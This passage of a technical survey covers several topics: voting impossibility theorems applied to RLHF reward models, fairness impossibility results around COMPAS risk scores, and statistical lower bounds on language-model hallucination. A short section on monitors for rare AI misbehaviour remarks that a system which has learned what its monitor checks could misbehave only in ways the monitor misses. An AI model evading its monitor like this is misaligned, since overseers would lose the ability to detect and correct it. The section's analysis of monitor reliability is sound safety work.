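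Their main theorem about voting concerns pairs of profiles that *contradict* each other, which means that every voter reverses at least one strict preference between the first profile and the second. They ask whether some expression could detect such contradictions from the group results alone, without false alarms when no voter has reversed a preference. They prove that this is impossible for any rule that satisfies unanimity and IIA and has no dictator:

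1. By a version of Arrow's theorem that they prove elsewhere, two contradictory profiles both produce the cycle symbol.
2. Any expression that receives only the group result must therefore treat the two profiles alike.
3. So it cannot detect the contradiction between them without also reporting that a profile contradicts itself.

This underdetermination argument works for every possible application map, so it doesn't depend on self-reference. The conclusion isn't specific to Arrow's theorem either. Under the Borda count, if one voter ranks the options a, b, c and the other c, b, a, all three tie. If the two voters exchange ballots, each reverses every preference, but the result is the same tie. No expression can detect this contradiction, even though the Borda count never produces a cycle.

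Fixed points also have opposite effects in the two fields. In arithmetic, a fixed point is the sentence that makes the system incomplete, whereas in voting, fixed points correspond to a dictator, and contradictions are easy to detect if the group always copies the dictator's ranking exactly. Livson and Prokopenko call this "a subtle difference", and they later gave the paper the more cautious title *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*. They also leave open how their systems relate to Lawvere's theorem, which covers Gödel's argument. So nobody has yet shown that Arrow's theorem follows from a diagonal argument.

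The new mathematics is mostly in the version of Arrow's theorem that the argument borrows. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet’s Paradox*, prove that every rule that satisfies unanimity and IIA and has no dictator produces a cycle for some profile. This result is close to Arrow's theorem, since pairwise comparisons fail to form a ranking only if they contain a cycle. But the proof also constructs the profiles that produce cycles. D'Antoni had done this for strict rankings by writing each voter's preferences between a and b, b and c, and c and a as three binary digits. Six of the eight combinations are rankings, and the other two, 000 and 111, are cycles in opposite directions. Livson and Prokopenko add a third symbol for ties, which extends the method to all the rankings that Arrow's theorem covers.

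## Voting theorems applied to learning from human feedback

In RLHF, developers usually fit one reward model to many raters' comparisons of responses. When the raters disagree, the fitting procedure combines their comparisons into a single ranking, so it works as a voting rule. The raters are the voters, the responses are the options, and the order of the responses' rewards is the group's ranking.

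### The Borda count inside the reward model

Most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a rater prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). They choose the rewards r that make the observed comparisons most likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that these rewards rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count. Here, a response's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to another response drawn at random.

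1. At the best-fitting rewards, a tiny change to r(y) doesn't improve the fit. By calculus, this means that the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all z equals the average share of raters who prefer y to z.
2. That average share is y's Borda score.
3. The average of σ(t − r(z)) over all z is a function of t alone, and it increases with t. Its value at t = r(y) is y's Borda score.
4. So a response has a higher reward exactly if it has a higher Borda score.

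The proof covers one prompt at a time. It assumes that developers know how the raters split on every pair of responses, that each response can receive any reward regardless of the others, and that the best-fitting rewards are finite. The last assumption fails if, for example, every rater prefers one response to all the rest, because raising that response's reward then always improves the fit.

Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A:

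| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Borda total | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Best-fitting reward, with C set to 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Suppose three of five raters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins, and the fitted model predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, although 60 percent prefer A to B. If we remove C, A beats B by three to two. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so the rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Including C raises B's score relative to A's because all five raters put B above C, while only three put A above C.

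The result also depends on how often C is sampled. Against a random opponent other than C, A's share of the raters is 10 percentage points higher than B's, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. Against C, B's share is 40 points higher than A's. B therefore ranks first exactly when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. This means that the number of paraphrases of C a language model produces can determine whether A or B ranks higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but it requires defining how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

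Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The rewards then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. A wins under this rule whether or not C is included, but the rule violates independence in other cases.

The next stage of RLHF can magnify a small difference in reward. In the standard formula, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. At β = 10, a language model that initially gave A and B equally often would give B about 21 times as often as A after training.

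### Which of Arrow's conditions apply

Of Arrow's requirements, the Borda count fails only independence. However, some of the assumptions behind Arrow's theorem may not hold for AI systems.

Raters' preferences may be restricted, because their judgements may depend on only a few features of a response, such as its length and accuracy. If only one feature matters and three responses score 0, 1 and 2 on it, only two of the six strict rankings are possible, and majority rule never produces a cycle. Adding features quickly removes this exception. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows that with d features, weighted sums of the features can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the responses' feature values happen to fit a special pattern. The paper's experiments use 768 features, enough for Arrow's theorem to apply in full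 to a typical set of several hundred responses.

An AI system can also give different people different answers, so it doesn't always need one ranking for the whole group. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate each user's reward function from a few comparisons. They warn that this personalisation may reinforce users' existing views. Personalisation also doesn't settle cases where the answer affects other people, such as whether an assistant should help someone write malware.

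A third possibility is to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the responses so that, whichever response its pick is compared with, on average at least as many raters prefer the pick as prefer that response. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, it picks each option a third of the time. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, as A does among the five raters, the lottery always picks that response. The lottery remains maximal when a response it never picks is removed, which is a form of independence, but near-copies of a response can still change the probabilities. *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates such a lottery by training a language model to produce responses that raters prefer to those of competing models.

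Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair in itself. They suggest that a voting rule with several winners could select a few representative answers for the system to list together.

### Rewards that share parameters

Real reward models compute every reward from the same parameters, so changing one response's reward also changes others, and the link with the Borda count no longer holds exactly. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call *linear social choice*. Each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and both the raters' preferences and the learned reward are weighted sums of these features.

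"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry model, or minimising any similar convex measure of error, can violate unanimity. The learned reward may rank response B above response A even when every rater prefers A. It can also fail to reproduce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when some choice of the reward model's weights would produce that ranking.

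Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a case that has only one rater. Suppose the rater's score for a response is half its first feature plus its second:

| Response | Features | Rater's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The squares of the learned weights must add up to 1, which limits their size. A large weight on the first feature separates a clearly from both b and c, which greatly improves the fit. Since b and c are almost identical, ranking them wrongly worsens the fit only slightly. The best-fitting weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, and they rank b above c, although the only rater prefers c.

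This failure comes from combining a limit on the weights with a measure of error that lets a better fit on one comparison make up for a worse fit on another. Arrow's theorem doesn't explain it, because a rule that copied the only rater's ranking would respect unanimity and independence. That rater would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, but would have nobody else to overrule. With several raters, disagreement can replace the explicit limit, because a large gap between the scores of two disputed responses always fits at least one rater's comparisons badly.

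More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. As with compression, the order of the quantifiers matters. For each degree there is some set of responses on which the rule fails, but their construction needs more responses as the degree rises, from 4 for degree 1 to 112 for degree 10.

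Using only the majority's choice on each pair doesn't help either. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule of this kind violates unanimity in some case, and their proof relies on underdetermination. They construct a set of majority preferences that no weights can reproduce, so the rule has to reverse some of them. Because the rule uses only the majorities, it returns the same ranking for every group of raters that has them. Whichever ranking it returns, one of these groups unanimously rejects part of it.

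The paper's own rule also uses the unanimous preferences. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others in majority votes. Suitable weights always exist, because each rater's own weights respect everything the raters agree on. The rule satisfies unanimity and returns the majority ranking whenever some weights can produce it.

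That guarantee depends on the raters' preferences being weighted sums of the features. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and let the reward of each response differ from the weighted sum by a separate adjustment. Their method keeps the adjustments small while penalising weights that contradict comparisons the raters agree on. Developers can then discard the adjustments and use the weights on new responses.

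The new method was tested on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. Each trial combined 500 elections, in which five people had ranked four statements. The ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of the other majority preferences. The new method reversed 0.44 and 1.72 percent, respectively. Violations of unanimity therefore occur in real data, though much less often than violations of other majority preferences. These figures are for the comparisons used to fit the rewards, so they don't show how well either method generalises to new statements.

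Hollender and Kraiczy prefer changing the data to changing the training method. For linear rewards and under some further assumptions, they recover unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. The majority ranking can still fail. Real comparisons don't meet these conditions, but developers can choose which pairs to show raters or give some pairs more weight.

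They also propose treating written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. Unanimity matters more in this setting because three principles will often agree on which of two responses is better, while hundreds of raters rarely do.

### Raters who misreport their preferences

The three of the five raters who prefer A can make A win by lying. If two of them rank C above B, B's total falls to 5, C's rises to 4, and A wins with 6. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this is very hard to achieve for rules that pick one winner without using chance.

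In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study rules that may use chance, for people whose preferences are weighted sums of features. They assume that the system faces a known mix of questions, each a choice between two responses, and that a person's benefit is the average over these questions. Under these assumptions, a rule is strategyproof if and only if it offers each person a menu of possible outcomes that depends only on the other people's reports, and always selects that person's favourite from it. This describes every strategyproof rule, but how to construct them all remains an open problem.

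One family of possible rules takes a separate vote on each question. If a vote for a response never makes that response less likely, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. The central example is the *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and answers as that person would. If the five raters are equally likely to be drawn, it chooses A over B with probability 3/5, because three of them prefer A. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people may have any preferences, random dictatorships are the only randomized strategyproof rules that respect unanimity. When preferences are restricted to weighted sums, other rules also meet these conditions, such as a majority vote on each question.

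Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with random responses can give everyone the same average benefit as a random dictatorship, or come as close to it as we like. Developers therefore don't have to store a separate model for each person.

Ordinary RLHF already does this if the questions in training have the same distribution as those in use, raters always choose the response they prefer, and each rater has the same weight on every question. This result is compatible with the successful lie about C, which works if the system always gives the response with the highest reward. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the system instead chooses between two responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes gives the one with the lower reward. Their unanimity condition is also weaker than that of Ge and colleagues, since it applies only when everyone has exactly the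 same preferences.

Random dictatorship gives people no incentive to lie about their preferences, but it ignores how strong those preferences are. Suppose 99 people each gain 1 unit from response X and lose 1 from Y, while one person loses 1,000 from X and gains 1,000 from Y. Choosing Y gives a total benefit of 901. Random dictatorship chooses X 99 percent of the time, for an average total of about −883. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the best total can be arbitrarily large. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, because such extreme conflicts didn't arise.

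### Whether Arrow's theorem limits alignment

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) uses voting theory to argue that RLHF cannot align an AI system with everyone. Part of the argument is that, by Arrow's theorem, no unique voting rule lets developers train a system while treating all raters equally. The theorem doesn't show this, because the Borda count treats all raters equally and instead violates another of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

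Mishra's other argument uses a theorem by Amartya Sen. If a rule must accept all possible preferences, it cannot both respect unanimity and give each of two people the final say over a private matter. Sen's example concerns two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a scandalous novel. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

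- Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it.
- Lewd has the final say on whether Lewd reads it or nobody does, and prefers to read it.
- Prude has the final say on whether Prude reads it or nobody does, and prefers that nobody does.

Each of the three outcomes therefore loses to another. Mishra's version, with three statements about a political party, doesn't produce this cycle, because one rater's favourite statement meets every requirement. Sen's theorem is still correct, but it shows only that the requirements conflict for some sets of preferences. They don't conflict when raters agree on everything, for instance. The theorem therefore doesn't support Mishra's claim that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

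As a remedy, Mishra recommends systems that serve particular groups of users. Personalisation can protect private choices, but it gives up unanimity to do so. An assistant that let each user decide whether to read the novel would give it to Lewd, although both people would rather Prude read it. Overriding that shared preference seems reasonable, since it is partly about what somebody else reads.

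Conitzer and colleagues take Arrow's theorem as a reason to weaken independence and then choose carefully among the many rules that remain. They give an example with 23 voters, of whom 4 rank the options A, B, C, 4 rank them A, C, B, 9 rank them B, C, A, 4 rank them C, A, B and 2 rank them C, B, A. Each option wins under one well-known rule:

| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20 | C |
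| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a cycle, and the rule ignores the narrowest one, for A over B | B |

This reading fits the theorem better than Mishra's. The example also supports one of Mishra's recommendations, that developers should disclose their voting rules, because two companies with identical raters could otherwise train quite different systems without anyone knowing why. Still, losing independence may matter more in RLHF than in an election, where the list of candidates is public. In RLHF, a developer's own model usually generates the responses that raters compare, and the choice of responses can change the result.

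*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures how much independence a rule loses in practice. It removes each candidate in turn and counts how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. A score of 1 means nothing changes, and 0 means every removal reverses the whole ranking. A second score measures agreement with majorities, using the pair of candidates on which the fewest voters agree with the result. It is 1 if the result respects every majority and 0 if it reverses a unanimous preference. For the five raters, the Borda count scores 0.67 on both.

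Sana and colleagues applied the scores to 1,070 Scottish local elections and to simulated ones. In one Scottish ward, the Borda count scored 0.93 for independence and 1.00 for agreement with majorities. Plurality voting scored 0.80 and 0.44. The 0.44 means that for some pair of candidates, only about 31 percent of voters agreed with the result. Across the Scottish elections, the Borda count most often had the highest scores of the five rules compared. So the Borda count, which Bradley–Terry training uses implicitly, violates independence relatively mildly, at least in elections with a few candidates, none of them added to influence the result. The scores are weaker evidence about sets of responses full of paraphrases.

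### Objectives for whole populations

Voting theorems assume a fixed group of people. Some decisions also affect how many people will exist and how well they will live, and philosophers have proved impossibility theorems about ranking such outcomes. One principle in these theorems is that we should avoid the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. As *On Controllability of AI* explains, the proofs show that several plausible principles together imply a cycle of possible worlds, each of which must be better than the one before. No function that gives each world a number can satisfy all the principles, because numbers can't increase all the way round a cycle.

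In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) concludes that systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Eckersley turns the impossibility theorems into uncertainty theorems, which give a minimum for how uncertain a system should be about which outcomes are better. This does not help if the system assigns probabilities to several objective functions and maximises their average, because that average is another objective function and the original theorems apply to it. To avoid them, the system would have to do something else when its principles conflict, such as leaving the decision to people.

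## Base rates, averages and conflicting fairness measures

Courts in the United States use statistical scores in decisions about bail, parole and sometimes sentences. One such score, COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years, and concluded that the scores were biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score, and among those who did, they were about half as likely to have a low-risk score.

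Northpointe replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants with that label reoffended. Anthony Flores and two colleagues added that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had described the data correctly. Both could be right because the two groups had different *base rates*. A base rate is the share of a group that has the property being predicted, and in these records 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

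### The theorem on risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the two sides were asking for things that no imperfect score can combine when base rates differ. Call people positive if they have the predicted property and negative if they don't. The theorem concerns scores between 0 and 1 and has three requirements:

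- *Calibration within groups*: among the members of each group with a score of z, a share z are positive.
- *Balance for the positive class*: positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: negative people have the same average score in both groups.

The proof needs only school algebra:

1. Let a group have base rate p, and let x and y be the average scores of its positive and negative members. The average score of the whole group is px + (1 − p)y.
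2. By calibration, 100 people with a score of 0.3 include 30 positive ones, and their scores also add up to 30. Adding up over all scores shows that the group's average score is p.
3. So p = px + (1 − p)y, which gives y = (1 − x)p/(1 − p).
4. Suppose another group has the same x and y but a different base rate. Then p/(1 − p) is different too, so the equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − x is zero.
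5. That makes x = 1 and y = 0. Since no score is above 1 or below 0, every positive person scores 1 and every negative person scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

Suppose that scores are calibrated and that reoffenders in both groups have an average score of 0.6. With the base rates from Broward County, non-reoffenders must then have an average score of 0.42 among black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants.

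If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three requirements without perfect prediction. One way is to give everyone the shared base rate, p, as their score, but a judge can't use that score to distinguish between individuals.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's own estimates as much as to software. It also needs no richness assumption, because any imperfect score breaks at least one requirement for any two groups with different base rates.

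### The same conflict with yes-or-no labels

Chouldechova proved a version for tools that only label people as high-risk or low-risk. It uses four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label.
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label.

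They satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

We can check this by counting. In a group of N people, pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders have a high-risk label. Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of non-reoffenders with that label, and dividing by the (1 − p)N non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate. The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

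| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone with a high-risk label | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A non-reoffender in the first group is four times as likely to get the wrong label as one in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

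With base rates of 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants if the PPV and false negative rate were the same for both groups. ProPublica found a larger ratio because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for black defendants. So the equation makes some imbalance unavoidable, but it doesn't determine which one. In the table, we could lower the false positive rate to 0.05 in both groups and keep the PPV at 0.8, but the tool would then miss 80 percent of the reoffenders in the first group.

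### Accounting identities

Both proofs rest on an *accounting identity*, an equation between averages that holds for every group by arithmetic alone. Once we fix some of the averages, the identity determines the rest. If the identity contains the base rate, two groups with different base rates usually can't have the same values for all the other averages.

Some identities allow fairness measures to be equal across groups even when base rates differ. A tool's accuracy in a group with base rate p is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR). *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) treats equal accuracy and equal error rates as another version of the impossibility. But a tool whose error rates are both 0.2 is 80 percent accurate at any base rate, so it can satisfy both conditions without predicting perfectly. To prove an impossibility, one has to show that the only values satisfying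 the identity at two different base rates are useless or unattainable.

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) derive a more general identity for scores whose overall average is correct. It involves a weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the imbalance in errors between them. For yes-or-no outcomes, this sum equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how much the mix of groups differs between people with positive outcomes and people with negative ones. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is the special case in which both kinds of unfairness are zero. The product is then also zero, so either the score is perfect or the base rates are equal.

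The identity also implies that if developers reduce one kind of unfairness without making the score more accurate, the other kind must grow. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many methods for making scores fairer mostly traded one kind of unfairness for the other, and those that lowered accuracy tended to increase total unfairness. A more accurate score always has a smaller total, so in this setting accuracy and fairness go together more than people often assume.

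### How large the conflict is

Few people would insist that two averages be exactly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also prove an approximate theorem. If all three requirements hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or the average score of positive people is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

At a tolerance of 1 percent, f is about 0.105, so a 12-percentage-point difference in base rates, as in Broward County, still requires nearly perfect prediction. At 5 percent, f is about 0.32, so the theorem doesn't restrict scores for these defendants.

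*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a sharper bound, which is proportional to the tolerances. The difference in base rates, multiplied by the average gap between scores and outcomes in either group, is at most the difference in the groups' calibration errors plus a weighted average of the two imbalances. If the base rates differ by 0.12 and the average gap is 0.4, the product is 0.048, so a calibrated score has an average imbalance of at least 4.8 percentage points. Many people might accept an imbalance of that size.

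Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that satisfy Chouldechova's equation and are nearly equal in two groups, varying each rate in steps of one percentage point. Over a range of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 when the rates had to match exactly to 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. When the rates could differ by up to 5 points, many combinations satisfied the equation even for base rates that differed by nearly 20 points.

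They then searched five real datasets for a set of people that a tool could select while keeping all three measures close between groups. Only 3 of the 32 combinations of outcome and group had no such set of any size. The difference in base rates poorly predicted which ones. One of the three was a Ukrainian language exam, where the base rates were 4.3 percent for women and 10.7 percent for men. Such sets did exist for long commutes in New York, where the rates differed by up to 21 percentage points between racial groups but were closer to 50 percent.

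Some of these solutions are less useful than the count suggests. In a set of diabetes patients, the base rates were 90 percent for women and 45 percent for men, and solutions existed only when the tool selected 5 to 10 percent of the patients. A tool that selects 5 percent and is right about 70 percent of those misses about 94 percent of the people at risk. Both groups' false negative rates are then close to 100 percent, so they can't differ much. Bell and colleagues also show only that a fair selection exists, since their search uses the true outcomes. They leave open the problem of training a model to make that selection.

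### Which measure should give way

Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend how to resolve the conflict, but they call calibration clearly crucial. If the same score means different risks in different groups, a judge has a reason to treat two defendants with that score differently. ProPublica's measure reflects a concern for defendants who will not reoffend but whose chance of being wrongly labeled high-risk depends on their race. Neither concern rests on a statistical mistake, so the theorem doesn't determine which is more important.

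Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, and says the effect of an imbalance depends on what happens to people with a high score. Suppose they get 12 months in prison and everyone else gets 2. With the false positive rates from the table, non-reoffenders in the first group serve 1.5 months more on average than those in the second, because 10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5. If a high score instead brings help, such as tutoring for a student at risk of failing, Bell and colleagues suggest looking at the false negative rate, because it measures how many of the people who need help miss out.

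It may also be possible to apply different measures to scores and decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a result by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar that calibrated scores can, under certain conditions, lead to decisions with equal error rates. For example, take base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 again:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
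| The two scores in use | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.06 |
| Share of positive people with the higher score | 80% | 80% |
| Share of negative people with the higher score | 20% | 20% |

Both sets of scores are calibrated (0.06 is rounded). A court that detains everyone with a score of at least 0.5 has the same error rates in both groups. Predictive parity fails, since 80 percent of the detained people in the first group would have reoffended but only half of those in the second. The average scores of people who would have reoffended also differ between the groups, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues requires. This compromise seems reasonable if the judge sees the scores, but less so if the judge sees only the labels.

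A group's base rate can also depend on how the outcome is measured and on the decision rule itself. The outcome in such data is usually a new arrest, so heavier policing of one group can raise its measured base rate even if both groups behave the same way. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* describes a model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to offend partly in response to the rule. In this model, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates across the groups if the evidence about people has the same distribution in both.

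### Alarms for rare misbehaviour

Chouldechova's equation doesn't depend on what the label is for, so it also applies to monitors that look for misbehaviour by AI systems. Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of misbehaviour and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases, and that misbehaviour occurs once in 1,000 cases. Among 100,000 cases:

- 100 involve misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 99 of them.
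- 99,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9 percent.

Developers can easily miss this if half of their test examples are misbehaviour, because 99 percent of the monitor's alarms in that test will be right. The monitor has the same error rates in the test as in real use, and only the base rate differs. In real use, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half the alarms to be right, and to about 0.011 percent, or one harmless case in 9,000, for nine in ten to be right.

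This limit applies to a single monitor with given error rates and is not an impossibility theorem. A second monitor with the same error rates could check the 1,098 flagged cases. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it flags about 98 of the 99 real cases and 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 91 percent of its alarms are right. But two monitors built in the same way will often make the same mistakes. The 99 percent detection rate is an average over the misbehaviour in the test, and a system that has learned what the monitor looks for could misbehave only in ways the monitor misses.

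### Falsehoods from calibrated language models

A diagonal argument shows that every language model errs on some possible set of facts, but not how often. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use averages to derive a minimum error rate. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

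Here calibration means that a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the source of its training text. If we collect all the statements that a calibrated model produces with a certain probability, their average frequency in the source equals that probability. Suppose the training text contains no errors and 20 percent of its facts appear exactly once:

1. About 20 percent of future facts from the same source will be new. To see why, take one fact out of the training text at random. It is new relative to the rest exactly if it appeared only once. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
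2. A calibrated model therefore has to give at least about 20 percent of its probability to statements that were not in its training text.
3. Almost all plausible statements of this kind are false, since Wilkins could have had countless other lunches. Nothing in the training text indicates which are true.
4. So almost all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

The share of true statements among the plausible unseen ones plays the part of a very low base rate, so a model that guesses is nearly always wrong. In full, the theorem is that with a probability of at least 99 percent,

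hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for every fact and perfect calibration, a share of 20 percent gives a minimum of about 19 percent.

The proof assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. As with the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems, this means the learner can't use what it has seen to predict what it hasn't. If people's lunches follow habits, a model can learn those habits and make fewer mistakes. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the conclusion that some hallucination is unavoidable from the stronger one that its rate is close to the share of unseen facts. It also points out that without the assumption about frequencies,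 the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound no longer rules anything out.

A model that only repeats its training text never produces a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated because it gives new facts no probability. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most the share of facts seen once, so the lower bound on that rate can't be much higher in general. They see no statistical reason for models to invent books and articles, since the titles of real ones usually appear many times in the training text, or to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. When models make these errors, the cause must be something else, such as their limited capacity.

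The simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) fit the theorem. The hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate.

### Generating and recognising true statements

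*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) replaces the argument about unseen facts with a more general one. It shows that a calibrated model that cannot tell true statements from false ones must produce false ones. Let E be the number of plausible false statements and V the number of true ones. The model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/E, and as rejecting it otherwise.

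1. Suppose the model accepts a share a of the false statements. There are aE of them, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model produces them with a total probability of at least a.
2. Suppose it rejects a share b of the true statements, counting each by how often it occurs in the training source. If the model is calibrated at this one threshold, it gives rejected statements a total probability of b.
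3. The true statements among these can account for at most V/E of that probability, because there are at most V of them and each has at most 1/E. The rest goes to false statements.
4. So the model produces falsehoods at a rate of at least a + b − V/E.

In a test where half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, this way of classifying them has an error rate of (a + b)/2. The rate of falsehoods is therefore at least twice the classification error, minus V/E and any miscalibration at the threshold.

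This extends the earlier result to errors with other causes, such as a model that is too simple. A model that predicts from only the previous two words can't determine whether "out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common. The theorem also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know", and it gives a usable bound for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the term with the factor of 300 subtracts 0.82 from the older bound and leaves little of it. The corresponding term in the new bound is 2/364. With 100 million training examples and 20 percent of the prompts appearing once with a real answer, a calibrated model errs at least 18 percent of the time.

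Calibration at a single threshold is also easier to justify. If a model gave accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text. *Pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, should therefore remove most of the discrepancy.

Later stages of training don't have to preserve calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that haven't had this later training. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. So the theorem explains where many falsehoods come from, but not why developers fail to remove them.

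Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when unsure because of the way developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

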